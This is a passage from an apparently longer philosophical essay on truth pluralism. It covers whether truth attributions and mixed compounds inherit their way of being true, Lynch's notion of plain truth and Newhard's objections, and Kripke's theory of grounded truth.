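The main difficulty, even once the word is clear, is that many simple claims mix topics. The philosopher Marian David gave the example "Immoral acts happen in space-time." "Breaking that promise was wrong" is mixed too, since breaking a promise is an event with a date and a place. Lynch once suggested paraphrasing such claims, so that "causing pain is bad" becomes "we ought not cause pain", but the paraphrase may not mean the same thing, and there may not always be one. Another proposal is to classify claims by their predicate. "The Mona Lisa is beautiful" would then be an aesthetic claim and "Speeding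 is illegal" a legal one, even though both are about physical things.

Lynch later stopped sorting claims into strict domains, which Wyatt thinks was hasty. To explain why a certain claim must cohere, rather than correspond, to be true, a pluralist can list the concepts in the claim, but she must also say something general about concepts of that kind. She then groups the claim with all the others that contain such concepts, and that group is a domain.

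His own solution lets a claim belong to several domains. Claims are true by correspondence by default, but a claim containing a concept that can't represent anything is true by coherence or something like it. In his example, "Charlie is delicious", where Charlie is a beet, belongs to both the domain of ordinary objects and the domain of taste. Because the concept of being delicious plausibly doesn't represent a feature of the beet, the claim can only be true by coherence.

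Wyatt's rule gives a definite answer for each simple claim, though not always one a pluralist would want. Shapiro mentions the claim that objects near the earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 metres per second per second. If concepts of numbers don't represent either, as the scope problem suggests, then the rule makes this claim true by coherence. The same goes for "this jar contains 200 grams of salt", and most claims in physics would be true by coherence rather than correspondence. A pluralist could avoid this by saying that numbers in such claims only help to describe a physical quantity, but then the presence of a concept isn't enough to settle how a claim is true.

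Pluralism can also be defined without domains. Gamester, in *Truth pluralism without domains*, defines it as the view that different claims are apt to be true in different ways, which leaves open whether the differences follow the boundaries between subjects. Wyatt's demand for an explanation still applies, since any pluralist should be able to say why a particular claim is true in one way and not another.

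### Trees, cruelty and humour

In 1960 Quine asked why anyone should think that "true" has one sense for mathematical laws and another for suspects' confessions, when the difference between a true law and a true confession might just be the difference between laws and confessions. Mark Sainsbury made the same point against Wright in 1996. His examples were oak trees, cruelty to cats and Buster Keaton's films, and he thought that "the differences between trees, cruelty, and humor" explain whatever pluralists want to explain.

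Most pluralists reply that they never said "true" was ambiguous. Wright holds that there is one concept of truth for all subjects, and Lynch holds that there is also one property. That answers the objection as Quine and Sainsbury worded it, but Dodd has used the same thought against the scope problem itself. Even if numbers don't cause anything and jokes depend on what amuses people, these seem to be facts about numbers and jokes rather than about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to football, where a player can score from a corner kick or off an opponent's foot, yet it is far from clear that there are therefore several properties of having scored.

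Wright thinks an account that stopped there would be incomplete. On his view, we can give the meaning of any declarative sentence by saying under what conditions it is true, but kinds of talk differ in how they relate to reality. For example, a claim about distant uranium might be true even if no possible evidence could show it, but a claim about comedy could not. He takes such contrasts to show that truth consists in different things for different subjects.

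A critic can also explain this contrast without pluralism. Perhaps to be funny is to be apt to amuse people with a certain sense of humour, whereas uranium has no such disposition. "That joke is funny" could then correspond to a fact about people's dispositions to laugh, and the limit on what could be true would come from the nature of funniness. The truism about belief doesn't help the pluralist either. If in every subject it is correct to believe what is true, that is a reason to think truth is one thing, which Lynch accepts and deflationists can also accept. The Encyclopedia's 2018 revision says that pluralists had yet to deal adequately with the objection, which seems to put the burden of proof on them.

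Some philosophers, such as Gila Sher, try to combine parts of both views. Sher holds that truth is always correspondence but that correspondence takes different forms. Physical claims correspond through the physical structure of the world and logical claims through its formal structure. She doesn't need domains, because she works out the form of correspondence from the parts of each sentence. "Causing pain is bad" gets a physical component from "causing", a mental one from "pain" and a moral one from "bad".

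If Quine and Sainsbury are right that there is only one way to be true, a truth attribution is true in that way too. Only people who think that claims about jars and promises are true in different ways have to choose between the inheritance view and its rivals.

### Inheriting a way of being true

The obvious first answer for a pluralist is the inheritance view, on which a truth attribution is true in the same way as the claim it is about. If "7 is prime" is true by coherence with arithmetic, then so is "it is true that 7 is prime". "It is true that this jar contains salt" is true by correspondence, as the claim about the jar is, and "it is true that breaking that promise was wrong" is true in whatever way moral claims are. The rule can apply repeatedly, so "it is true that it is true that 7 is prime" is also true by coherence with arithmetic.

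The idea that a truth attribution inherits the claim's way of being true is appealing partly because the attribution seems to owe its truth to the claim. It is true that the jar contains salt because the jar contains salt. But the attribution could owe its truth to the claim without being true in the same way. A child may be a citizen by descent because her mother is a citizen, even though the mother was naturalised. The equivalence schema doesn't settle the matter either. It guarantees that the claim and the attribution are true together, but leaves open what makes either of them true.

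Frege and Ramsey held that "it is true that 7 is prime" has the same content as "7 is prime". One content can't be true in two ways, so for them inheritance would have been trivial. Robert Brandom could say the same about blind attributions, since he gives "what Chen said is true" the same content as Chen's claim. Pluralists can't borrow this argument as easily, because they think truth is a substantial property, and someone who ascribes a property to a claim seems to be saying something about it that isn't part of the claim.

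The inheritance view is in tension with the idea that a claim's subject matter decides how it is true. "7 is prime" is about a number, but "It is true that 7 is prime" appears to be about a proposition, and it isn't obvious that propositions belong to arithmetic. The tension is greater for "what Chen wrote is true", if it means that for some p, Chen wrote that p, and p. Suppose he wrote on a slip of paper that breaking the promise was wrong. The attribution is then partly about a man and a slip of paper, and claims about such things are good candidates for correspondence, but the inheritance view says the attribution is true in the way moral claims are.

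"It is true that breaking that promise was wrong" arguably contains the concept of wrongness, so under Wyatt's rule it is true by coherence, as the inheritance view requires. "What Chen wrote is true" contains no moral concept, so it is true by correspondence, the default, unless the concept of truth is itself one that can't represent. The odd result is that two people who call the same moral claim true would be saying things that are true in different ways because only one of them knew what Chen had written.

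### Everything Stewart says

Lynch rejected the inheritance view in "Three Questions for Truth Pluralism" (2013). His most damaging objection is that the view is "hopeless" for general attributions such as "Everything Stewart says is true", because Stewart may talk about many subjects.

Suppose Stewart has made three claims: that 7 is prime, that this jar contains salt, and that breaking the promise was wrong. All three are true, so "Everything Stewart says is true" is also true. But it can't be true in the same way as the claims it covers, because they are true in different ways, and there is no reason to pick one of those ways over the others. If he had made claims only about arithmetic, the attribution could have been true in the way arithmetic is, but a single true remark about the weather would then have changed how it was true. If he had never said anything, the attribution would be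 true automatically on the usual logical reading, but there would be no claim for it to inherit from.

A defender of the inheritance view might apply it claim by claim. "Everything Stewart says is true" would be a long conjunction, and each part would inherit its way of being true from the claim it is about. Wright has explored a similar idea, though in defence of his own pluralism. He suggests that a generalisation is true just in case each claim it covers is true in its appropriate way. This gives a condition for the general attribution to be true, but it doesn't make the attribution true in the way that any of Stewart's claims is. If having only true instances counts as a way of being true, it is a new way that the attribution didn't inherit from those claims.

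The long conjunction also omits the claim that Stewart said nothing else, which it needs because his three claims could all be true while a fourth was false. This missing claim is about what Stewart said, and nobody checks it by looking at numbers or promises. It would presumably be true by correspondence even if he had spoken only about ethics.

The defender can give a better version using Nuel Belnap's conditional assertion, on which the speaker asserts only Stewart's three claims. Each can then be true in its own way, and there is no general claim whose truth needs explaining. But this version has trouble with general attributions that people use without asserting them. In "If everything Stewart says is true, he should write the textbook", the words after "if" have to state a single condition, and the speaker may not believe any of Stewart's claims.

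The inheritance view could also be restricted to explicit attributions, or to explicit and blind ones. That would preserve the three standard examples. But "what Stewart said is true" and "everything Stewart said is true" are nearly equivalent if he made only one claim, and it would be strange for them to be true in different ways.

### True in one way or another

If there are several ways of being true, there seems to be a further property that every truth has, that of being true in at least one of them. With T1, T2 and so on for the particular ways, such as correspondence and coherence, Nikolaj Pedersen defines it like this:

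T(p) if and only if T1(p) or T2(p) or … or Tn(p).

Pluralists can also use this disjunctive property to explain valid arguments. In the argument "Anyone who broke that promise did wrong; he broke it; so he did wrong," the second premise may be true by correspondence and the conclusion by coherence, so a pluralist has to explain what a valid argument preserves. JC Beall answered that if the premises are each true in some way, the conclusion only has to be true in some way too. Christine Tappolet replied that being true in some way then looks like a single kind of truth shared by all true claims.

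That is a problem for pluralists who say that all truths share no such property. They could deny that T is a genuine property. Some philosophers recognise properties only where there is a real similarity, and a teaspoon and a Tuesday are hardly similar just because each is either a teaspoon or a Tuesday. More moderate pluralists can accept T and add that it is less basic than correspondence or coherence, since a claim has T only because it has one of them. Critics doubt that anything so thin could be what all inquirers aim at. Wright has reservations too, because he thinks a pluralist has to explain why correspondence and coherence are both forms of truth rather than just two items on a list.

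With T available, "what Chen said is true" can mean that what Chen said is true in one way or another, and the speaker needn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions this reading of general attributions. Wright gets a similar result without a disjunctive property. He says that someone who calls everything Socrates said true means that it all falls under the concept of truth.

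These proposals explain what a speaker says about Stewart's claims, but the inheritance view is about the speaker's own claim. A claim has T only by having one of the properties on the list, so the pluralist still needs to say which of them "Everything Stewart says is true" has. She could add a property for generalisations to the list, but then the attribution would again be true in a way that Stewart's claims are not.

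### Is "P coheres" true by coherence?

Lynch's argument against coherence as a theory of all truth also bears on single attributions. Suppose someone claims that "breaking that promise was wrong" coheres with a certain system of moral beliefs. As Shapiro explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lynch denies that this claim about coherence is itself true by cohering with the system. Whether a system is coherent is not, in Lynch's words, "a matter for that system to decide". Someone's confused moral beliefs might include the belief that they all fit together, but that wouldn't make them coherent. The claim about coherence must be true either by cohering with some other system, which raises the same question, or in some way other than coherence.

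Shapiro thinks the regress is especially awkward for mathematics. Suppose that "there are infinitely many primes" is true because it coheres with the standard axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms have to be consistent, and the claim that they are consistent is also mathematical. If that claim is true by coherence with a stronger theory, such as set theory, then set theory has to be consistent too. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this sort can prove its own consistency. In ethics, a pluralist could end the regress by saying that claims about which beliefs cohere aren't moral claims, and are true in some other way. Shapiro sees no similar way to end it in mathematics, except perhaps by saying that mathematical claims correspond to a realm of mathematical objects.

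Suppose that truth in ethics simply is coherence with the right system. Then someone who says that "breaking that promise was wrong" is true is saying that it coheres with that system. By Lynch's argument, this attribution is not made true by its own coherence with the system, so the inheritance view fails for an ordinary explicit attribution, without relying on Stewart.

The defender may reply that "it is true that breaking that promise was wrong" does cohere with the system, since anyone who holds the moral belief and accepts the equivalence schema can add the attribution without conflict. But the confused person's belief that his beliefs fit together may cohere just as well with his other beliefs. A claim can cohere with a system and still be true because of something else.

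Lynch and Edwards distinguish truth from coherence, even in ethics. For them, someone who calls a moral claim true isn't saying that it coheres, just as someone who says a team won isn't saying how many goals it scored. So they can accept everything Lynch says about "P coheres" without drawing the same conclusion about "P is true". They still have to say what makes "P is true" true, and Lynch answers that truth itself does.

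## Can a truth attribution be plainly true?

In Lynch's theory, every true claim has a property that manifests its truth. For "this jar contains salt" the property is correspondence, and for "breaking that promise was wrong" it is a lasting kind of coherence he calls concordance. But Lynch thinks that for some claims the property that manifests truth is truth itself. These claims are plainly true, and they include truth attributions and compounds (claims joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if").

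Lynch's definition allows truth to manifest itself, odd as that may sound, because truth has all of its own essential features. It is harder to say what plain truth explains, and whether a pluralist who accepts that some claims are plainly true can avoid saying the same of all true claims.

### A claim about a number and a promise

"7 is prime and breaking that promise was wrong" is true if both halves are. Suppose the first half is true because it coheres with the axioms of arithmetic, and the second because it belongs to the right sort of system of moral beliefs. The whole conjunction seems to have neither property, since the axioms of arithmetic imply nothing about promises and a system of moral beliefs doesn't make 7 prime. Philosophers call this the problem of mixed compounds. Christine Tappolet raised it as an objection to pluralism about truth in 2000, and Timothy Williamson had made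 a similar point in 1994.

Some compounds are even more awkward. On the usual logical reading of "if", "If 8 is prime, then this jar contains sand" is true even when the jar contains salt, because 8 isn't prime. Both parts are then false, so neither has a way of being true that the whole could share.

Lynch's solution is that compounds are plainly true, but their truth depends on their parts. He calls this principle weak grounding: a compound can't change truth value unless some atomic claim (one not built from other claims) does. Since 7 is prime and breaking the promise was wrong, the conjunction of those two claims is true, and Lynch doesn't have to find a further fact about both numbers and promises for it to correspond to.

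Plain truth also helps with mixed inferences, which draw on more than one subject. Someone who accepts a claim about arithmetic and a claim about ethics may infer their conjunction, which belongs to neither subject. On Lynch's view, both premises and the conclusion have the single property of truth, though a different property manifests it in each.

### Why attributions need a different explanation

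"It is true that 7 is prime" is atomic, not compound, in Lynch's sense. Like "the jar is heavy", it ascribes a property to one thing, in this case a proposition. Weak grounding covers only how compounds depend on atomic claims, so it doesn't explain what makes an attribution true.

Lynch could try a similar principle for attributions, that an attribution changes its truth value only if the claim it is about does. That works for "it is true that 7 is prime", but not for "what Chen wrote is true", because its truth also depends on what Chen wrote.

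General attributions raise another problem, which is how they could be composed of atomic claims. In his review of Lynch's book, Shapiro asks this about the claim "in Euclidean space, there is a straight line between any two points". He suggests rewriting the theory in terms of satisfaction, the relation Tarski used to define truth. For example, the number 7 satisfies the condition "x is prime". "Everything Stewart says is true" would then be true because every claim satisfies the condition "if Stewart said x, then x is true". This is an improvement, but it assumes we already know what it takes for a single claim to satisfy "x is true", which the account of attributions was supposed to explain.

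The philosopher Jay Newhard points out that being about truth doesn't make an attribution plainly true. Similarly, a sentence that calls a painting beautiful need not be beautiful itself.

Newhard considers a better explanation, which starts from the familiar idea that a true claim is true because things are as it says. Applied to an attribution, it gives this:

"It is true that this jar contains salt" is true because it is true that this jar contains salt.

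It is true that this jar contains salt because this jar contains salt.

On this explanation, the attribution is true because of how things are with the salt. Lynch's own truism about objectivity couldn't provide this explanation, because an "if and only if" doesn't show which side explains the other. But the idea that a true claim is true because things are as claimed applies to claims about salt and promises as much as to attributions, so it gives no reason to think that attributions are true in a special way.

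### If truth can manifest itself once, why not always?

Shapiro raised a related worry in a 2011 article in the journal *Analysis*. The parts of a compound can come from any subject. If truth can manifest itself for compounds about numbers, jars and promises, it seems well suited to do so for atomic claims about them too. Correspondence and concordance would then be unnecessary, and pluralism would collapse into the view that everything true is true in the same way.

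Newhard thinks the collapse actually occurs. His argument uses Lynch's 2013 definition of manifestation, which changed "essential" features of truth in the 2009 version to "conceptually essential" ones. Truth has all of its own conceptually essential features, and we can know this a priori, so truth manifests truth. The definition isn't limited to compounds or attributions, so this result can't be confined to them. Every true claim has the property of truth, and therefore one property manifests truth in every subject, although the scope problem was supposed to show that no single property could.

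Newhard considers, on Lynch's behalf, the reply that the scope problem concerns robust properties such as correspondence, about which a theory has a good deal to say, and that Lynch's description of truth as the property with certain features may be too thin to make it one of these. Newhard answers that the central problem, whether or not the property is robust, is that claims differ so much in subject that no one property is suited to manifest truth in all of them.

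The reply seems stronger than Newhard allows. Correspondence fails as an account of all truth because some claims seem to be true without it, whereas no claim could be true without truth. Lynch already says that all true claims share the property of truth, so it does his view little harm if that property also manifests itself in each of them.

But Newhard's argument does show that self-manifestation can't set attributions apart. If truth manifests itself in "this jar contains salt" as well as in "it is true that this jar contains salt", then Lynch has to define plain truth more narrowly. He could say that a claim is plainly true when truth is the only property that manifests its truth. He would then need to explain why the claim about the jar must also correspond to something while the attribution need not.

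Lynch's new wording doesn't provide this explanation. Wright objected that being manifested by correspondence is itself an essential feature of truth, and the new wording may help against this objection because people can have the concept of truth without having heard of manifestation. (According to Edwards's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lynch had also answered Wright directly in 2012, and Wright discussed the answer that year.) But however Lynch describes the relevant features of truth, truth will have all of them.

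### Is truth a way of being true?

Newhard's second argument starts from the comparison with colour. Red and blue are ways of being coloured, but being coloured is not a way of being coloured. If someone asks what colour a flag is, "coloured" doesn't answer the question. Newhard concludes that nothing is a way of being itself, so the relation is irreflexive. Manifestation is supposed to capture the sense in which correspondence and concordance are ways of being true, so it should be irreflexive too. But by Lynch's definition, every property with conceptually essential features manifests itself. Truth would therefore have to both manifest itself and not manifest itself.

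Newhard admits that "way" has a broader sense in which a thing can be a way of being itself. Lynch never said that manifestation was exactly the relation between red and being coloured. But Lynch can't give up the comparison entirely, because if correspondence and concordance aren't ways of being true in the ordinary sense, it is unclear what makes him a pluralist.

He might do better to say that plainly true claims are true without being true in any particular way. A striped flag is coloured because its stripes are, even though it isn't any one colour all over. Similarly, a conjunction is true because its parts are. The comparison fits compounds quite well but attributions less well, since "it is true that this jar contains salt" has no parts that relate to it as stripes relate to a flag.

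Newhard also argues that Lynch's list of core truisms is too long. If there had never been any believers, it would have been true that there were none, so truth's connections with belief and inquiry may not be essential to it. He thinks only two truisms belong on the list: that a true claim says how things are, and that it is true because things are that way. From this and the first collapse argument, he concludes that a correspondence theory holds for all truth. Lynch had said in his book that one can accept his general picture without settling the exact list. And most deflationists accept both of the truisms Newhard keeps, so the collapse might just as well lead to deflationism.

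### Trying to contain plain truth

The simplest repair would be to say that truth manifests itself although some other properties don't. Manifestation would then be like liking, which is neither reflexive nor irreflexive because some people like themselves and others don't. Newhard doubts that a relation of this kind would still show that correspondence and concordance are genuine forms of truth, since on Lynch's account they count as forms of truth because they share its essential features. The repair also seems to leave the original problem unsolved, since even one case of self-manifestation conflicts with the idea that nothing is a way of being itself. And if truth does manifest itself, the definition gives no reason why it should do so only for some claims.

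Lynch could instead add a condition about subject matter. Correspondence would manifest truth only in claims about things like jars, and truth would manifest itself only in compounds and attributions. This blocks the collapse by stipulation, but it requires a satisfactory way to sort claims by subject matter. In *Pluralism and Paradox* (2013), Aaron Cotnoir quotes Lynch's admission that types of concepts "shade off into one another", which suggests that some claims will have no definite domain. The condition also has odd results. "7 is prime" would be true by coherence, but "7 is prime and 7 is prime", which only repeats it, would be plainly true.

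Another option is to give every combination of subjects its own truth property. Three subjects would require seven properties, counting one for each subject by itself, and ten would require 1,023. Two compounds about the same subjects would still share a truth property, even though they can depend on their parts in different ways, as compounds with "and" and "or" do.

Edwards proposed that compounds belong to a domain of their own, logic. A conjunction is true when it satisfies the logical rule for "and", which requires both parts to be true. Newhard objects that this domain contains compounds about every subject, so its truth property threatens to replace the others, just as plain truth did. The objection seems weaker here, because "7 is prime" has no parts for a rule of logic to apply to, so a property that consists in having the right sort of parts couldn't replace coherence or correspondence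 for atomic claims. But attributions have no such parts either, so Edwards's rules don't cover them.

Attributions are less of a problem for Edwards's later theory, which compares truth to winning, because coherence and correspondence only determine which claims are true and nothing has to manifest truth. He would need a rule for attributions, and an obvious one is that an attribution is true if and only if the claim it is about is true. Newhard objects that coherence and correspondence then aren't really truth properties, and that Edwards is a pluralist only in name. That seems partly a dispute about labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only strong pluralists, who say that no truth property belongs to all truths, have to deny that all true sentences are true in the same way.

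### Doing without plain truth

All these repairs assume that mixed compounds are a serious problem. Gamester (2019), in *Logic, Logical Form and the Disunity of Truth*, argues that they aren't, because logic requires only that a conjunction has its truth property exactly when its two parts have theirs. These can be three different properties, though critics of pluralism often assume that a conjunction has to be true in the same way as its parts.

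His proposal is that the truth of a conjunction consists in its joining one truth to another. The same recipe works for any claim constructed with "and", "or", "not" and "if", however long. For example, "7 is prime, and either this jar contains salt or breaking that promise was wrong" is true when

"7 is prime" has the truth property for arithmetic, and either "this jar contains salt" has the truth property for jars or "breaking that promise was wrong" has the truth property for ethics.

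This produces infinitely many truth properties, one for each form of compound. Gamester thinks his opponents have little reason to object, because they agree that each true compound meets the condition his recipe gives for it. They just add that the compound also has the same truth property as its parts.

Having only one truth property doesn't make compound claims easy to explain, either. Suppose that truth is lasting warrant, and that someone hid a coin in one of two boxes and then burned both, so nobody can ever find out which one held it. "The coin was in the left box or the right box" has lasting warrant, but neither half does, so the whole claim would be true although neither half is. Coherence theories have a problem with "not", because a claim and its negation may both fail to cohere with a set of beliefs that supports neither. People who hold these theories may have answers, but they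 have to explain compounds just as pluralists do.

Gamester makes a similar point about inference. Validity requires only that if the premises are true, each in its own way, the conclusion must be true in its own way too. Logicians' claim that valid arguments preserve truth suggests that one property has to pass from the premises to the conclusion, but some valid arguments have no premises for it to pass from.

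Gamester's recipe covers only logical compounds, but a pluralist could write similar recipes for attributions. The truth of "it is true that this jar contains salt" would consist in its ascribing truth to a claim that is true in its own way. "What Chen wrote is true" would be true if Chen wrote exactly one claim and that claim is true in its own way. "Everything Stewart says is true" would be true if each of Stewart's claims is true in its own way. The resulting properties do what Lynch wanted from plain truth, without requiring truth to manifest itself.

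Zhang offers strong pluralists a different substitute in *A Quasi-Deflationary Solution to the Problems of Mixed Inferences and Mixed Compounds*. The argument concerns substantive properties. A property is substantive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if there is more to its nature than our concept of it reveals. Strong pluralists think that truth is many such properties, none of which belongs to every truth. If "true" named one of these properties in "every truth is true", the sentence would be false. It clearly isn't false, so Zhang concludes that "true" doesn't name a substantive property there and is only a device for generalising, as deflationists say it is everywhere.

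The same goes for the definition of validity. We can say what makes a particular argument valid without using the word "true". The argument "Cats are cute, Felix is a cat, so Felix is cute" is valid because, necessarily, if cats are cute and Felix is a cat, then Felix is cute. We need the word "true" only to say this about all arguments at once. Zhang thinks that mixed compounds, such as "Snow is white and chocolate is tasty", are also true in the deflationary way. "Snow is white" gets its meaning from what it represents, while "chocolate is tasty" may get its meaning from the conditions under which people may assert it, and no substantive truth property applies to their conjunction.

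A deflationist will ask why "true" should name a substantive property in "it is true that snow is white" if it doesn't need to name one in its most demanding uses, in logic and in general attributions. Zhang stresses that the equivalence schema permits it to, and that strong pluralists can still give the concept of truth an important role in explaining other things. That makes the mixed position consistent, but to show that it is better than deflationism, strong pluralists need something that only the substantive properties can explain.

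### One kind of truth and many methods

Truth attributions would need no special treatment if every truth were plainly true. Deflationists can say that every truth is plainly true, since they deny that truth consists in anything. Misak, who is not a deflationist, says so too. In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, she argues that pluralists have mistaken differences in how people assess claims for differences in truth.

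Misak gives three reasons for rejecting Lynch's and Wright's kind of pluralism. She thinks it multiplies kinds of truth to solve problems that are really about inquiry. It also requires an elaborate account of moral, causal and mathematical properties, some of which look very strange. And once pluralists accept correspondence as one kind of truth, critics can say that it is the only real kind, and that superassertibility and coherence are just the best we can manage elsewhere. Lynch can partly answer this third objection by saying that moral claims have the same property of truth as claims about jars, but strong pluralists can't give that answer.

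Instead of defining truth, Misak lists "marks" of truth, which she takes from the philosopher David Wiggins. Truth is one of the main things we assess beliefs for. Under favourable conditions, people would come to agree on a true belief, and the best explanation of their agreement would involve the belief's being true. Whether a belief is correct depends on something distinct from the belief. Every true belief is true in virtue of something, though each need not have its own separate fact. Finally, any conjunction of true beliefs is true. On this account, "7 is prime and breaking that promise was wrong" is true if both halves are true, and there is no further question about which kind of truth it has.

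Misak combines these marks with Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that a true belief is one that further inquiry and debate would never overturn. What counts as inquiry depends on the belief. For a moral belief, it includes looking at people's motives for holding it and listening to the experience of those affected. Misak doesn't expect inquiry to settle every question. If she has $1,000 to give away, there may be no truth about whether she should choose Oxfam, a local food bank or Doctors Without Borders. But it may be true that she should give it to one of the three, and false that she should give it to a white supremacist organisation.

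She also draws on Ramsey's criticism of the early Wittgenstein, who had treated "all humans are mortal" as an endless conjunction about particular people. Ramsey thought that believing such a generalisation means having a rule for meeting the future, which includes being ready to judge any human one encounters to be mortal. If this extends to general truth attributions, someone who believes that everything Chen says is true would be ready to believe whatever he says next. They wouldn't need a list of his claims or even know what the claims are about, and his first false statement would show that their rule is bad.

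Pluralists can object that Misak's account readmits their view. She says that beliefs have the marks of truth "in the way that is appropriate to the kind of belief", and she quotes Ramsey's remark that the relation between true beliefs and facts may be of different types for different forms of belief. Lynch might say that these types are what he means by manifestation. He and Misak may mainly disagree about whether philosophers have to describe the types. Lynch thinks a theory of truth is incomplete without this description, while Misak thinks that each field of inquiry can work out what is true in it and that nobody needs to add a metaphysics.

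Some of Misak's examples will also bother realists. She thinks we probably can't assess as true or false the claim that fewer people would have caught covid-19 if Boris Johnson had not missed five emergency meetings in the spring of 2020. His attendance might have sped up public health measures or slowed them down. A realist can agree that nobody will ever know and still think the claim is either true or not. This dispute is about how truth relates to inquiry, and people who agree that there is only one kind of truth can disagree about it.

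### Does "true" change its meaning?

If "true" meant one thing in chemistry and another in ethics, someone who said "everything Stewart says is true" would have to choose a meaning. In *One “True” Meaning* (*Ergo*, 2024), Mankowitz considers several tests that linguists and philosophers use to find out whether a word has more than one meaning, or shifts its meaning with the context as "I" does. She finds no evidence that "true" does either.

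One test for ambiguity is whether someone can apply a word to something and also deny that it applies, without contradiction. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" makes sense if the speaker is pointing at a riverbank. "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" sounds contradictory. If "true" were ambiguous, as some pluralists think, that sentence should also have a consistent reading, on which the claim is true in the way claims about humor are but not in the way claims about jars are.

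Another test uses a word once to cover two supposed meanings. "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" sounds like a bad joke. But it sounds normal to say that two claims are true, one that Chaplin was funny and the other that he died in 1977. This is good evidence that "true" doesn't have unrelated meanings, as "bank" does. It is weaker evidence against closely related meanings, because words with such meanings often pass the test. In "She heard about the book and later picked it up at the library", for example, she heard about a literary work and picked up a physical copy.

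If a word shifts with the context, the same sentence can be true from one speaker and false from another. A philosopher who says "I am a philosopher" speaks truly, but someone who isn't a philosopher would say something false with the same words, because "I" refers to the speaker. Nobody seems to have found a convincing example of this kind for "true" in ordinary talk about facts and tastes.

Mankowitz also discusses experiments by Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun. In one story, Jill tells Robert that she will go to a party, but she changes her plans and doesn't go. Robert, relying on what she told him, tells Anne that Jill is at the party. Asked whether his answer was true or false, 59.6% of participants chose "true". In another version, Jill tells Robert that she won't go, but he forgets this and says she is at the party, and she turns out to be there. Here 65.2% chose "true". Reuter and Brun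 suggested that some people use "true" for correspondence with reality and others for coherence with what the speaker had reason to believe.

Mankowitz thinks the results don't support this. The 59.6% was not significantly different from an even split, and the difference for the 65.2% was only marginally significant. The participants might have misunderstood the question, or answered arbitrarily because they found the task confusing. Besides, most philosophers who say that "true" has several meanings expect the meaning to change between subject matters, not between two readings of the same plain statement about who is at a party.

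A failure to find ambiguity doesn't prove there is none, and Mankowitz doesn't claim that the tests suit "true" perfectly. But she has another reason to doubt that "true" is ambiguous. People who hear an ambiguous word normally have to settle on a meaning. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one, and someone who hears that dogs can become pregnant at twelve months has to take the word in the first sense. People who hear "it's true that corndogs are tasty" don't seem to make such a choice about "true".

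This evidence counts most against people who think there are several concepts of truth, and much less against Wright and Lynch, who agree that the concept is the same everywhere. A word with one ordinary meaning can apply to things with different underlying natures. People called certain green stones "jade" for centuries before chemists found that they were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. No linguistic test of the word would have revealed this. So the linguistic evidence fits both the view that every truth is plainly true and Lynch's view that truth is one property with several manifestations.

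### How to check a plainly true claim

Even if Lynch is right that "it is true that breaking that promise was wrong" is plainly true, anyone checking it still has to look into the promise. The truisms about truth imply that the attribution is true only if breaking the promise was wrong.

Edwards's comparison of truth with winning illustrates this. Even if winning is the same property in chess as in football, nobody has a general method for detecting wins, and an arbiter checks who won a chess game by looking at the board, not by counting goals. Likewise, a truth attribution can be plainly true and still inherit the way the original claim is verified, and on Misak's view the two naturally go together.

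The same applies to compound claims. Someone who has proved that 7 is prime, and who is 70% confident that breaking the promise was wrong, should be 70% confident in the conjunction. All her doubt is about the promise, so neither another proof that 7 is prime nor a better theory of what makes conjunctions true would reduce it.

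## What happens when truth attributions refer to each other, or to everything a source says?

Most of the examples so far involve calling claims about salt, numbers or promises true, but people also call truth attributions true. Suppose a witness says that her neighbour's account of an accident is true, and a lawyer adds that what the witness said is true. To check the lawyer's statement, someone has to check the witness's statement, which means checking the neighbour's account against what happened in the accident. But if two witnesses each say only that the other is telling the truth, checking either statement just leads back to the other and never reaches an accident.

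### Teaching someone the word "true"

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, imagined explaining the word "true" to somebody who doesn't yet understand it. The rule is that she may assert that a sentence is true exactly when she may assert the sentence itself, and deny that it is true exactly when she may deny the sentence. If she knows that snow is white, she can call "snow is white" true. At first the rule doesn't help her with sentences that contain the word "true", because she doesn't understand them. Kripke thought she could work out most of these in stages.

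Take four sentences:

A: Salt dissolves in water.

B: A is true.

C: B is true or D is true.

D: D is true.

At the start, she doesn't apply "true" to any sentence or deny it of any. She knows that salt dissolves in water, so at stage 1 she calls A true. That entitles her to assert "A is true", which is B, so at stage 2 she calls B true. Now she can assert "B is true". She can also assert C, because an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its parts is, even if the other has no truth value. At stage 3 she therefore calls C true. She never reaches a stage at which she can call D true, because she would first have to be entitled to assert D, which is the sentence "D is true".

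False sentences work the same way. She can deny that "salt is a metal" is true at stage 1, and at stage 2 she can deny that "'salt is a metal' is true" is true. She can call a general attribution true only after she has called every claim it covers true. Suppose Chen has made three true claims, and she can call them true at stages 2, 4 and 13. She can then call "everything Chen says is true" true at stage 14. For some general attributions, no finite stage is late enough. An example is a sentence that attributes truth to A, to "A is true", to "'A is true' is true", and so on without end. Kripke therefore continued the stages beyond the finite ones.

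A sentence that has gained a truth value never loses it at a later stage. The set of sentences in the language doesn't grow, so eventually a stage adds no new truth values. Kripke called such a stage a fixed point. The sentences the learner calls true are then exactly those that come out true when she uses the word that way.

### Why "this sentence is true" has nothing to inherit

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a truth value at some stage of this process. Someone checking an attribution goes through the stages in reverse. She looks for the claim the attribution is about, then for whatever that claim is about, until she reaches sentences that don't contain the word "true". She can go from C to B and from B to A, then test A by stirring some salt into a glass of water. If the salt dissolves, she has checked all three.

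An attribution's only verification method is the one it inherits from the claim it is about. D is about itself, so it has no other claim to inherit a method from. There is nothing anyone could look at to check D, which is different from a shortage of evidence. Nobody saw how the coin in the earlier example landed, but somebody could have looked.

Philosophers call D a truth-teller. If the learner had arbitrarily called D true or false at the start, no later stage would have forced her to change her answer. Each choice leads to a different fixed point. According to the lecture notes *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, one fixed point can make one truth-teller true and another false while leaving a third unsettled. By contrast, the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", has no truth value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence. If it is true,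 then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true.

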